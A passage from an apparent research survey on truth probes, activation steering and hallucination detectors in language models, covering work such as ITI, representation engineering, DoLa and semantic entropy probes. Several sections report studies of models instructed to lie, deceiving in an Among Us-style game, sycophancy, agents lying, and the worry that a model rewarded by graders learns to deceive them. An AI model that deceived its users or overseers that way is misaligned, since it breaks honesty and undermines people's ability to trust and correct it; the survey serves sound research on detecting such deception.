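| Cities and negated cities | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Larger than | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Larger and smaller than | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The directions clearly affect the model's judgement, but it is less certain that they do so because they represent truth. In the last row, a direction for probable text worked nearly as well as most of the truth directions, perhaps because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 for these translations. However, the probability direction was much less effective at making true translations look false, at 0.27 in the larger model compared with 0.89 for the direction from cities. Marks and Tegmark did not explain this result, or why combining "larger" and "smaller" worked poorly in the 13-billion-parameter model even though it had improved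 the probe's accuracy.

They drew on Azaria and Mitchell's sentences about companies and Levinstein and Herrmann's idea of testing negation for their data, and took their stated aim from the ELK report. Within six months, the hallucination research and the alignment research on truth probes had merged.

### One direction or two

Marks and Tegmark suspected that probes trained on ordinary sentences picked up "close association", the fact that Paris and France often occur together. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, made a similar idea precise. They were explicitly after lies, which they defined as false statements that a model makes knowingly. They proposed that true and false statements separate in a plane with two directions. One, t_G, points the same way for every statement. The other, t_P, reverses when the statement contains a negation. In symbols,

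h ≈ m + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where m is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 without a negation and −1 with one.

In the following invented example, m is zero, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2). The last two columns give the scores of two mean-difference probes. One probe uses only the two ordinary sentences, giving d = (2, 4), and the other uses all four sentences, giving d = (2, 0).

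| Sentence | Label | h | Ordinary only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Egypt | false | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Egypt | true | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The second coordinate is positive whenever the sentence contains "France", so it behaves like close association. The probe trained on ordinary sentences relies on it heavily and gets both negated sentences wrong, as Levinstein and Herrmann's did most of the time. Training on equal numbers of ordinary and negated sentences cancels the second coordinate and leaves general truth. If only 3% of the training sentences are negated, d moves only to about (2, 3.8), and the probe still gets the negated sentences wrong. A fitted classifier may give rare examples more weight than an average does, but the small share of negated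 sentences could partly explain why 550 negations helped so little.

*Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies from realistic situations. This was a large improvement over probes that failed on statements containing "not", and it suggested that their failure had a simple cause.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the two directions are an incomplete account, because a probe's results also depend on the layer where it is trained. Most earlier researchers had studied one layer closely. Poulis and colleagues trained a logistic probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, concentrating on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Probes trained on statements about cities were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated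 versions, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning that they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way did well on both the original and negated forms.

Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the variation due to truth each of Bürger's directions explained. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger's group had studied, each explained about 33%. In deeper layers, the general direction explained more than the other. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane spanned by the two directions is a stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent feature of how it represents truth. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for cities and negated cities were first opposite,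 then at right angles and finally aligned.

This suggests that detectors should avoid the early layers. But it doesn't explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed, since they used layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model, where the general direction should have been dominant. They had an older model, a nonlinear classifier and more varied sentences. Any of these differences might matter, but nobody has shown which.

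### Realistic and reworded statements

Statements about capitals and atomic numbers are easy to label, but few people need a lie detector for them. Poulis and colleagues review several attempts to move beyond such statements. In 2024, Junteng Liu's group found that a probe trained on one task often failed on others, and that training on more than 40 datasets helped. In 2025, Bao's group found that truth directions carried over well to logical combinations and alterations of simple statements, but less well to MMLU and TriviaQA, two large sets of exam and trivia questions. These questions differ from the training sentences in subject, clarity and difficulty, so it was unclear which difference caused the weaker results.

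A probe's output can also change when the facts in a statement don't. Haller's group corrupted the wording of statements in 2025 and found that the probes were more fragile than earlier work had implied. In their title, they attribute this to "superficial resemblance", meaning that truth can be read from the activations mainly when a statement resembles what the model has seen before. Another 2025 study, by Schouten and three co-authors, found that putting a premise in front of a statement could change the probe's output. That isn't necessarily an error, since a premise can be evidence, and people also judge a claim in the light of what they have just read. But it means that a probe's output depends on the statement's context and isn't a fixed record of what the model has learned.

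*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge, not truthfulness. Marks and Tegmark had suggested something similar, that smaller models might represent something like "accurate factual recall". Recall would explain why probes do so well on statements about cities, but it would also be a serious limitation for lie detection, since a model can recall the right facts to build a convincing falsehood.

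### Harder statements

Poulis and colleagues tried to isolate difficulty by keeping the subject the same and adding steps. Their factual tasks all concern the locations of cities. The easier ones state one fact, negate it or join two. The harder ones require counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Their arithmetic tasks have one, two or three operations, with wrong answers off by at most 10.

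Truth became readable in early layers for simple facts and in much later ones for counting and arithmetic, presumably because the model first has to work out the answer. At layer 25, a probe trained on single facts also did well on negated and joined ones, but much worse on counting. Training on a harder task didn't solve this, since a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained the information, but not along the direction that worked for shorter lists. Lists of two may be a special case, because the model can check each city separately without counting.

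The problem started even sooner in arithmetic. Probes trained on one operation worked well on new sums of the same kind but much worse on two operations, and those trained on two scored below 0.65 on three. The fault may lie in the models rather than the probes. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models could solve the sums, and an 8-billion-parameter model given "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" may not have worked out the answer by the final full stop, in which case it had made no judgement for a probe to find. The harder statements were also longer, as the researchers point out, so length may explain some of the drop.

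Transfer in the opposite direction was surprisingly good. A probe trained only on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple factual tasks. This result, from a newer model, agrees with what Marks and Tegmark found for number comparisons. The reported limits are compatible with a general truth direction for statements a model can easily check, but they are evidence against a single direction for everything it can work out.

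Ying and colleagues proposed in 2026 that truth directions form a spectrum from more to less general. They varied the kind of truth (empirical, logical or fictional) instead of the difficulty, and also found that probes trained on one kind didn't always work well on another.

### Instructions and their wording

Researchers usually train truth probes on bare statements, but a chatbot in use reads statements inside a conversation, often after a request to do something with them. Poulis and colleagues compared "The city of Paris is in France." with the same sentence placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For the simple factual tasks, the cosine similarity between the truth directions for the two formats was close to 0, which means the directions were nearly at right angles. Probes trained on bare statements also became much less accurate at some layers when the question was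 present.

The question seemed to make truth easier to find, however. Probes trained under differently worded questions had very similar directions. With a question in the prompt, the average AUROC of probes trained on one-operation sums and tested on simple facts rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and even probes trained on two-operation sums reached 0.96. One explanation is that a model only evaluates a statement fully when the prompt requires it. If so, a detector may work best when its designers first ask the model about each statement, but it would then measure how the model evaluates a claim on request, which is not necessarily what the model represented when it made the claim.

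*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied a related signal, whether an instruction had told the model to be honest or deceptive. It used five wordings of the instruction, training a probe on four and testing it on the one left out. The probe worked on the new wording at layers 24 and 32 of a 42-layer model, but in lower layers it depended on the wording it had been trained on. Four of the five wordings contrasted a pair of words such as "truth" and "falsehood" or "correct" and "wrong", and the lower-layer probes appeared to rely on these pairs. The other wording had no such cue, so a good average over all five is weak evidence of how well a probe would do without one. Detectors of strategic deception are open to the same error because researchers often train them with contrasting instructions.

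### What the words alone predict

In October 2026, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, applied a general check to Marks and Tegmark's results. Adi and colleagues had asked in 2016 how well a probe could do without the sentence embedding. Garg asks how well a classifier can do without the language model, using only counts of short runs of letters and words in each statement. Its accuracy is the "floor", and the share of the remaining range that a probe covers is

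U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. Garg sets it at 1 for these probes because the real value is unknown. A probe with an accuracy of 0.97 then scores U = 0 if the floor is also 0.97, and U = 0.94 if the floor is 0.49.

Both cases occur in the data. Within most of the single datasets the floor was near chance. But on the "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences it was 0.97 to 0.99, since a sentence that begins with "Ninety-one is larger than" is nearly always true whatever comes next. A truth probe trained and tested on those sentences shows almost nothing about the model. The transfer results held up much better:

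| Training sentences | Test sentences | Words only | Published probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller than | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 to 0.99 |

Some well-known probes failed this check. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and social class from Llama-2-Chat with an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg got 0.92 to 0.98 from the words of the conversations alone. The conversations were role-plays meant to reveal these attributes, so their wording may be enough to explain the probes' accuracy.

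Garg's baseline scores low partly because it only counts letters and words. It can't use the meaning of words that weren't in its training data, so it was unlikely to generalize from numbers to Spanish vocabulary. A baseline built from another model's activations, like Azaria and Mitchell's comparison with BERT, would be harder to beat. No baseline of this kind can distinguish truth from common belief.

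## Inference-time intervention and the steering of models towards truth

Azaria and Mitchell proposed marking or deleting a model's false sentences after it had written them. In June 2023, two months after the first version of their paper, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) released *Inference-Time Intervention*, which tried to make a model write true sentences instead. Their method, inference-time intervention (ITI), uses probes to find truth directions and shifts the model's activations along them as it writes each token. This Harvard group is separate from Li, Nye and Andreas, who ran the beaker experiments.

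This kind of steering can test whether a direction that predicts truth also influences what the model writes, but it does not detect anything by itself.

### What TruthfulQA measures

Li and colleagues worked mainly with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 categories such as health, law and superstitions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the questions to provoke "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model learns because people often write them. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered "You smash a mirror."

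Larger models generally did worse on TruthfulQA, which may be because they were better at imitating people. But Lin and colleagues had also dropped draft questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, so the benchmark may partly reflect that model's weaknesses. GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions at best, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering "No comment". Graders therefore also judge whether each answer is informative, and the main score is the product of the two rates. LLaMA-7B, the model that Li and colleagues studied most closely, was truthful 31.6% of the time and informative 96.7% of the time, for a main score of 30.5%. Li and colleagues graded the answers with versions of GPT-3 trained on human judgements, and found that these graders slightly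 overestimated truthfulness.

### From attention heads to a shift in activations

Each transformer layer contains several attention heads, which gather information from other tokens and add it to the layer's activation. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Li and colleagues split TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-answer pairs, with each answer either true or false, and saved every head's output x at the last token. They then trained a logistic probe for each of the 1,024 heads.

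Many of the probes on individual attention heads did no better than chance. The best, on a head in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out pairs, and a single probe on all the heads together reached only 84.4%.

Li and colleagues reported that a probe was about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, and took this as a sign that the model "knows" more than it tells. But the two tasks are very different. The model has to produce an answer to a question written to mislead it, while the probe only has to classify answers as true or false. Always choosing "false" would score about 56%, because the dataset has more false answers than true ones.

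To steer the model, they ranked the heads by probe accuracy and changed the output of only the top K. In simplified notation, the activation h becomes

h′ = h + Σ Qᵢ(xᵢ + α σᵢ θᵢ)

where the sum runs over the heads in the layer. Here xᵢ is the output of head i, and the matrix Qᵢ converts it to the full length of the activation. The direction θᵢ has length 1, σᵢ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and α sets the strength. For heads outside the top K, the added term is zero. If a head's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2 along its truth direction, an α of 15 moves each output by 15 × 0.2 = 3.

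After trying various settings on 81 questions, Li and colleagues chose to shift 48 heads (K = 48) by 15 standard deviations each (α = 15). This takes each head's output far outside its normal range, but the model still functions because no single head has much influence. Shifting every head at once worked less well, even at a lower strength.

They also compared several choices of θ on LLaMA-7B, using the best strength for each:

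| Direction | True × informative (%) | True (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Random | 31.2 | 32.3 |
| CCS | 33.4 | 34.7 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 | 36.3 |
| Mean difference | 42.3 | 45.1 |

The random-direction control shows that merely disturbing the heads does not make the model more truthful. The mean-difference direction improved the score by 11.8 points, nearly three times the gain from the probe's own weights. Li and colleagues concluded that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text, as Marks and Tegmark also found four months later. The exact size of the mean-difference gain is uncertain, because the standard deviation across five runs was about 5 points.

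The CCS result is weak evidence about the method in general. Li and colleagues trained it on one true and one false answer to each question, whereas Burns and colleagues had paired each question with "Yes" and "No". Different answers vary in many ways besides truth, and they don't end in a common word whose effect can be averaged out.

### Gains and costs

ITI worked better on models that had already learned to follow instructions. It raised the combined score of Alpaca, an instruction-following version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The abstract describes this as an improvement in "truthfulness", but truthfulness alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. The two measures are close because Alpaca's answers remained informative. For Vicuna, a similar model, truthfulness rose from 55.6% to 88.6% but the combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%, which implies that the share of informative answers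 fell from about 93% to 84%.

A stronger intervention also made LLaMA-7B answer "I have no comment" more often, and the combined score fell beyond a certain strength. Li and colleagues left the balance to the user, since someone worried about false answers may accept more refusals.

With only 5% of the questions to learn from, the simpler method of putting examples in the prompt did better than ITI. On LLaMA-7B, prompting scored 49.5%, ITI 43.5% and fine-tuning on the same examples 36.1%. Combining ITI with prompting raised the score only to 51.4%.

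Li and colleagues printed all of LLaMA-7B's answers from one run, and some of the improvements are clear. With ITI, the model answered that the pieces of a smashed mirror will break, instead of predicting bad luck. But the answers they counted as newly true include the false statement that Salieri was not a contemporary of Mozart, and the single word "Jennifer" in reply to a question about an actress's surname. Some right answers also became wrong. When asked to complete the name of a federal state in the Gulf, the model changed its answer from the United Arab Emirates to the United States.

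The same directions and settings gave small gains on three other datasets. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. For the first two, the model chose between the right answer and a plausible false one written by GPT-4, so its improved score on Natural Questions was still close to the 50% expected from guessing. These results suggest that ITI did not simply fit TruthfulQA, but they don't show whether it made the model's own written answers to these datasets more accurate.

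### The ancestry of ITI

Most of ITI's components came from research outside ELK. Li and colleagues describe probes as a standard tool, citing Alain and Bengio, Belinkov and others. TruthfulQA appeared three months before the ELK report.

Kenneth Li and colleagues cite earlier work on activation editing for their intervention, including two papers from 2023. In one, several members of the same Harvard group had trained a model on the board game Othello and changed its moves by editing its activations. The other was by Hernandez, Belinda Li and Andreas. Belinda Li and Andreas had swapped activations between stories about beakers in 2021. Kenneth Li's group traces the general idea of disturbing activations to methods from 2019 for controlling generated text, and also mentions "steering vectors", which Subramani's and Turner's groups had used to change a text's style.

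Inference-time intervention is connected to ELK through CCS. Li and colleagues write that they follow CCS by "eliciting latent knowledge directly from internal activations". They thank Burns for discussions, and also thank Samuel Marks and Owain Evans. They don't cite the ELK report, but one of their reasons for avoiding training based on human approval is close to ARC's, that a model rewarded for pleasing its graders might learn to deceive them.

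ITI's technique is therefore largely independent of ELK, though its description of the problem is not. The Harvard group already had experience with probes and activation editing, and a suitable benchmark existed. CCS added evidence that language models have truth directions worth looking for. By April 2023, SAPLMA offered similar evidence with no visible influence from ELK, so something like ITI would probably have appeared anyway. Still, because of the contact with Burns, ITI can't count as a separate discovery of the idea behind CCS.

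### Representation engineering and honesty

In October 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues, many of them at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, combined reading and steering in one programme in *Representation Engineering*. The paper cites CCS, SAPLMA and ITI, along with linguistic work by Elazar's group and blog posts by Turner and others on adding vectors to activations. It also draws on the approach of some neuroscientists, who study patterns across whole populations of neurons instead of individual connections.

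In "Representation Engineering" (2023), Zou and colleagues took true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset and presented each to a chat model twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and used PCA to find the main direction of difference, which they called a reading vector. With this vector, they could identify which instruction the model had been given in held-out examples with more than 90% accuracy.

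Unlike a truth probe, the vector could not have learned to separate true statements from false ones, because the statements were true under both instructions. It had to pick up some effect of the instruction to lie, which makes it an early deception probe. However, it could have learned to recognise the instruction without representing any intention to deceive.

Zou and colleagues turned the vector into a lie detector by adding up scores from the middle 20 layers at each token. In one demonstration, a model played a student who had thrown away a teacher's gradebook and claimed to have a B+ instead of a D−. The detector responded to the lie, but also when the model merely discussed the temptation to lie. The researchers acknowledged this and left a fuller evaluation to later research.

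They then used such vectors to steer the model. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, adding a fixed vector raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2-Chat-13B from 35.9% to 42.4%. Adding a "contrast vector" raised it to 54.0%. This vector is the difference between the model's activations when it is told to answer truthfully and when it is told to answer untruthfully. It is computed separately for each question, but the method takes more than three times as much computation.

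Zou and colleagues attributed much of the model's original error to dishonesty, arguing that its answers departed from its internal concept of truth. That is a strong conclusion to draw from these results, because some of the apparent dishonesty may come from how the standard test elicits answers. The test scores a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as text. When the researchers instead asked the 70-billion-parameter version to rate how truthful each answer was, its accuracy rose from 29.9% to 59.2%, without any access to its activations.

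### Evidence that a direction affects the output

Zou and colleagues proposed three tests of a direction in a model's activations, beyond its accuracy as a probe: strengthen or weaken it and observe the effect, remove it and see what the model can no longer do, and restore it to see whether the ability returns. They applied the first two to directions representing how pleasant a situation is. Logistic regression gave the most accurate probe, but shifting activations along its direction had little or no effect on the model's text. The mean-difference direction did best across the tests.

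Successful steering is evidence that a truth detector's probe has found something connected to how the model produces its answers, and is not just exploiting an accidental pattern in its training sentences.

Steering a model along a direction can't establish that the direction represents truth. A direction for caution would also raise scores on TruthfulQA, where many questions prompt a model to confidently repeat a myth. A direction that doesn't change the model's behavior when used for steering may still detect lies well, but it would be less reassuring as a detector, because the model might be able to lose that signal without changing how it lies.

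### Contrasting layers

Another method from 2023 tried to make models more truthful without finding a truth direction at all. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, relied on the idea that factual knowledge enters a model's predictions mostly in its later layers. DoLa applies the model's output layer to the activations of an earlier layer, which shows what the model would have predicted at that point. It chooses the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones and gives each plausible token x the score

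log(q_final(x) / q_early(x))

where q is the probability that each layer gives the token. It then converts the scores back into probabilities. Suppose the question is the capital of Washington State, and the final layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.4 and the correct "Olympia" 0.3. If the early layer gave them 0.4 and 0.05, the ratios are 1 and 6. With only these two candidates, DoLa would give Olympia a probability of 6/7, or about 86%.

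On LLaMA-7B, DoLa raised the combined TruthfulQA score from 26.9% to 40.8%, close to the 43.5% that Chuang and colleagues list for ITI. It needed no labels except to choose a range of layers. DoLa was based on contrastive decoding, which compares the predictions of a large model and a small one to produce more fluent text. Chuang and colleagues wanted to reduce hallucinations. They cite ITI but neither CCS nor the ELK report, which is further evidence that work on truthful models drew on separate sources.

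DoLa worked less well on other models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested it on ten models and corrected a fault in the original scoring, which could favour an answer because of its length. The correction roughly halved LLaMA-7B's gain on one TruthfulQA measure, from 0.23 to 0.11. Pythia, an older model, also improved, but the other eight gained almost nothing or got worse. In the models they examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing that layer with an earlier one did little to distinguish them.

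### Steering outside TruthfulQA

Another weakness of ITI is that it applies the same shift whether or not the model is about to make a mistake. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) reports that this can spoil correct answers, and that adjusting the strength of the shift to the text gave better results on TruthfulQA. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works only for behaviour that the model represents well as a single direction.

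Finding a clear direction in a model's activations may not be enough to steer it towards truth. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes models whose honest and dishonest versions could be told apart by their activations, but a pilot steering experiment had negligible or inconsistent effects on held-out TruthfulQA questions.

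Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared general truth directions with directions that worked only for a particular kind of truth. They separated the two with an extension of iterative nullspace projection, the method that Ravfogel's group had developed to remove gender from word embeddings. They then steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions and measured

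log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

On average, the specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 and a general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, equivalent to multiplying the odds of the right answer by about 1.05 and 0.93. The specific directions mostly strengthened answers the model already favoured and seldom helped when it favoured the wrong one. Ying and colleagues suggest that general truth directions may be useful for monitoring but not for steering. Their general direction also had to cover sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user, and this may have made it poorly suited to factual questions.

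Steering models towards a source text can have a similar side effect. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) describes attempts to make models rely on a supplied passage when it contradicted what they had learned. The attempts succeeded, but they also made the models more willing to use any passage, so accuracy fell sharply when the passage was irrelevant.

The best results outside TruthfulQA concern honesty under pressure. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 training scenarios in which a model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw, and a user asked about it. They instructed the model to admit the mistake in one version and to deflect the question in the other, then trained a logistic probe on the activations from the two kinds of answer.

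Their methods combine a detector with a correction. Let v be the probe's direction at length 1, and let m be the point along it where the probe switches from "dishonest" to "honest". If a token's position ρ = h·v is below m, one method reflects it to the other side:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

With α = 1 and m = 0, a token at −3 moves to 3 and one at −0.5 moves to 0.5. Tokens above m stay where they are. A second method moves every token below m to a fixed target in the honest range.

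Herbster and colleagues tested both on Llama-3.3-70B, using the direction from their own scenarios throughout.

| Test | Without steering (%) | Reflection (%) | Fixed target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score on MASK | 53.6 | 75.5 | 81.2 |
| MASK, after fine-tuning on risky financial data | 46.2 | 74.6 | 79.4 |
| Games that the honest side won | 49 | 80 | 95 |

The direction in the second row came from the model before its fine-tuning and still worked afterwards. The last row comes from a game based on *Among Us*, in which impostors must deceive the other players. Steering the impostors made them lose far more often, but the win rate doesn't show whether they became honest or just played badly. The MASK results are more direct evidence of honesty, and they are much better than those of earlier researchers, who found that steering affected honesty only weakly. Herbster and colleagues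 credit the improvement to their more specific training data and their choice of layer.

Their success with a logistic probe is consistent with the results of Li's and Zou's groups, because the probe's direction in this case was very close to the mean-difference direction, so the choice between them hardly mattered.

These findings are compatible with those of Ying and colleagues if steering is better at changing whether a model's answers match what it represents than at improving its recall of facts. A model under pressure on MASK often already represents the right answer, but a model that gets a factual question wrong may have no correct answer for steering to bring out.

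The fixed-target method lowered Llama's performance on general tests because many tokens in ordinary prompts fell near or below the probe's boundary. The probe classified some harmless text as dishonest, so a lie detector with the same cut-off would raise many false alarms. Reflection preserved the model's abilities better because it moves tokens near the boundary only slightly.

Too much steering can also stop a model from working properly. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) used a detector to decide when to steer an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks through a series of actions. Without steering, half of the agent's test runs were honest. The honest share was highest at a steering strength of 2.0. At 2.5, fewer runs were dishonest but more ended in invalid results, so the lower rate of lying did not mean the agent was more honest.

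## Hallucination detectors that read internal states, 2023 to 2026

A detector can warn readers that a name, a date or a whole answer is probably invented, without changing what the model writes. After SAPLMA, the 2023 classifier of true and false sentences, much of the research on such warnings came from people in language processing and machine learning who rarely mentioned alignment theory. For example, Duan, Yang and Tam, who worked in a department of information systems and business statistics in Hong Kong, reported in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024) that the hidden states of LLaMA models differ between genuine and fabricated answers. The detectors that followed differ mainly in what their probes learn to predict and which tokens they read.

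### Predicting how much answers would disagree

A model that knows an answer should give the same one each time. In 2023 Kuhn, Gal and Sebastian Farquhar turned this idea into a measure called semantic entropy. One asks the model the same question several times, sampling its answers at random, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, then

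H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Ten answers that all mean Paris give H = 0. Seven for Paris, two for Lyon and one for Rome give H = 0.80, and ten different cities give H = 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

Measuring semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, therefore trained a probe to predict it from one answer. For each training question, the model writes its most likely answer, and the researchers save the activation at the last token. They then sample ten more answers, compute their semantic entropy, and choose the cut-off that splits the questions into high and low groups with the least variation within each. A logistic regression learns to predict the group from the saved activation. Because the labels come from the model's own behaviour, the researchers don't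 need to know the right answers.

They tested five models on four sets of questions, including TriviaQA and the biomedical set BioASQ. The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, and did nearly as well from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Some of the highest scores came from BioASQ, where a probe could succeed just by recognising yes-no questions, which have few possible answers. A better sign came from adding a passage that contained the answer, which raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 26% to 78% and cut its average entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training had included no such passages.

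Kossen and colleagues tested whether the semantic entropy probe helped to catch hallucinations by comparing it with a second probe, trained on the same kind of activations to predict directly whether the answer was correct. The two did about equally well on familiar sets of questions, but on unfamiliar ones the semantic entropy probe had an AUROC 2 to 11 points higher, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that uncertainty is easier to find in a model's activations because it is a property of the model, while a correctness probe may learn which topics in its training set the model is bad at. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either probe.

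No method based on disagreement between sampled answers can catch a mistake that the model makes every time. If the model answers "Lyon" ten times out of ten, the entropy is zero, and even a perfect semantic entropy probe would not flag the answer.

The paper builds on semantic entropy, on the calibration research of Kadavath's group, and on supervised truth probes such as SAPLMA. It mentions CCS as an unsupervised alternative whose validity others had questioned, and does not cite the ELK report. But Sebastian Farquhar worked in both fields. He had helped invent semantic entropy, and he also led the Google DeepMind critique of CCS.

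### Reading the tokens that carry the answer

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues changed where the probe is applied. The last author, Yonatan Belinkov, wrote the 2021 review of probing, which connects the paper directly to the earlier work in linguistics. The team counted every kind of error as a hallucination, including failed arithmetic and biased guesses.

Earlier probes usually read the last token of a response, which may come several sentences after the answer. A chatbot asked for the capital of Connecticut, for example, may write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and keep going. Orgad and colleagues let the model answer freely and used another model to find the words that carried the answer, here "Hartford". They labeled each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the accepted one, then trained a linear probe on the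 activation at the answer's last token. They did this for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets. The table gives AUROCs for two of the models.

| Method | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, trivia | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Lowest token score in the answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
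| Probe, last token of response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe, answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Probes worked best at the answer token in every case, though for Llama 3 on trivia the advantage was small. The probe at the end of the question read the model's internal state before there was any answer to judge, so it could only estimate how likely the model was to get that question right, much as P(IK) does.

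The probes transferred poorly from one task to another. Orgad and colleagues scored transfer generously, counting a probe that consistently ranked answers backwards as a success. Even so, a probe trained on one dataset rarely did better on another than a baseline that used the lowest token score and needed no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that call for similar skills, such as two trivia datasets. The team concluded that models have several separate representations of correctness instead of the universal one that Marks and Tegmark had proposed.

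Orgad and colleagues also asked Mistral each trivia question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. On questions the model got right only sometimes, this raised accuracy by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points. Part of that gain comes from selecting questions on which the model's usual answer was often wrong. But accuracy also rose overall on all three tasks tested, which is good evidence that the activations contained information the model's ordinary choice of answer did not use. They describe this as a model encoding the right answer while repeatedly giving a wrong one.

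That description is close to ARC's problem, but the paper does not cite the ELK report. It presents SAPLMA and Kadavath's work as its starting points and lists CCS among many earlier probes. However, its funding included an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy.

### Flagging invented names as they appear

A legal or medical answer can contain dozens of names, dates and citations, some real and some invented, so a single score for the whole response is of limited use. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a probe that scores every token as the model writes it (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*).

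Most of the work went into labeling the data. The researchers took 2,280 requests for factual information from an existing dataset and wrote about ten times as many new ones, on topics that included famous people and court cases. After the model answered, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity (a name, date or citation) and marked it as supported or not. Entities with too little evidence counted as invented. The labels are useful but noisy. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a test with deliberate errors, the labeling system found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

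The probe is a logistic regression near the end of the model, about 95% of the way through its layers. It has to cope with labels that are wider than the mistake. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, but every token in the phrase has the label "invented". The training loss therefore has two parts:

(1 − ω) × (loss summed over all tokens) + ω × (loss of the highest-scoring token in each entity)

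Suppose an invented date has three tokens and the probe gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. With a loss of −log p for each, the first part is 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 4.02, which pushes the probe to raise its score on tokens that contain no error. The second part is only 0.11, because one high score is enough. During training ω rises from 0 to 1. The probe starts by learning from every token, then becomes free to respond only to the one that gives the error away. (The full loss also gives tokens inside entities ten times the weight of others.)

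On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Allowing small changes to the model's weights during training raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90, but the detector then no longer reads a frozen model. The probes also detected wrong answers in mathematics, which their training had not covered. Training on short questions was not enough for probes to work on long texts, although probes trained on long texts did work on short questions. This is a problem for much of the earlier research, which used answers of a sentence or two.

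Obeso and colleagues trace their method to Alain and Bengio's probes, Marks and Tegmark's truth directions and others' work on invented entities. Some of the team belonged to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, but the team's stated motive was the harm that invented facts can do in medicine and law, not deception.

### Correctness or recall

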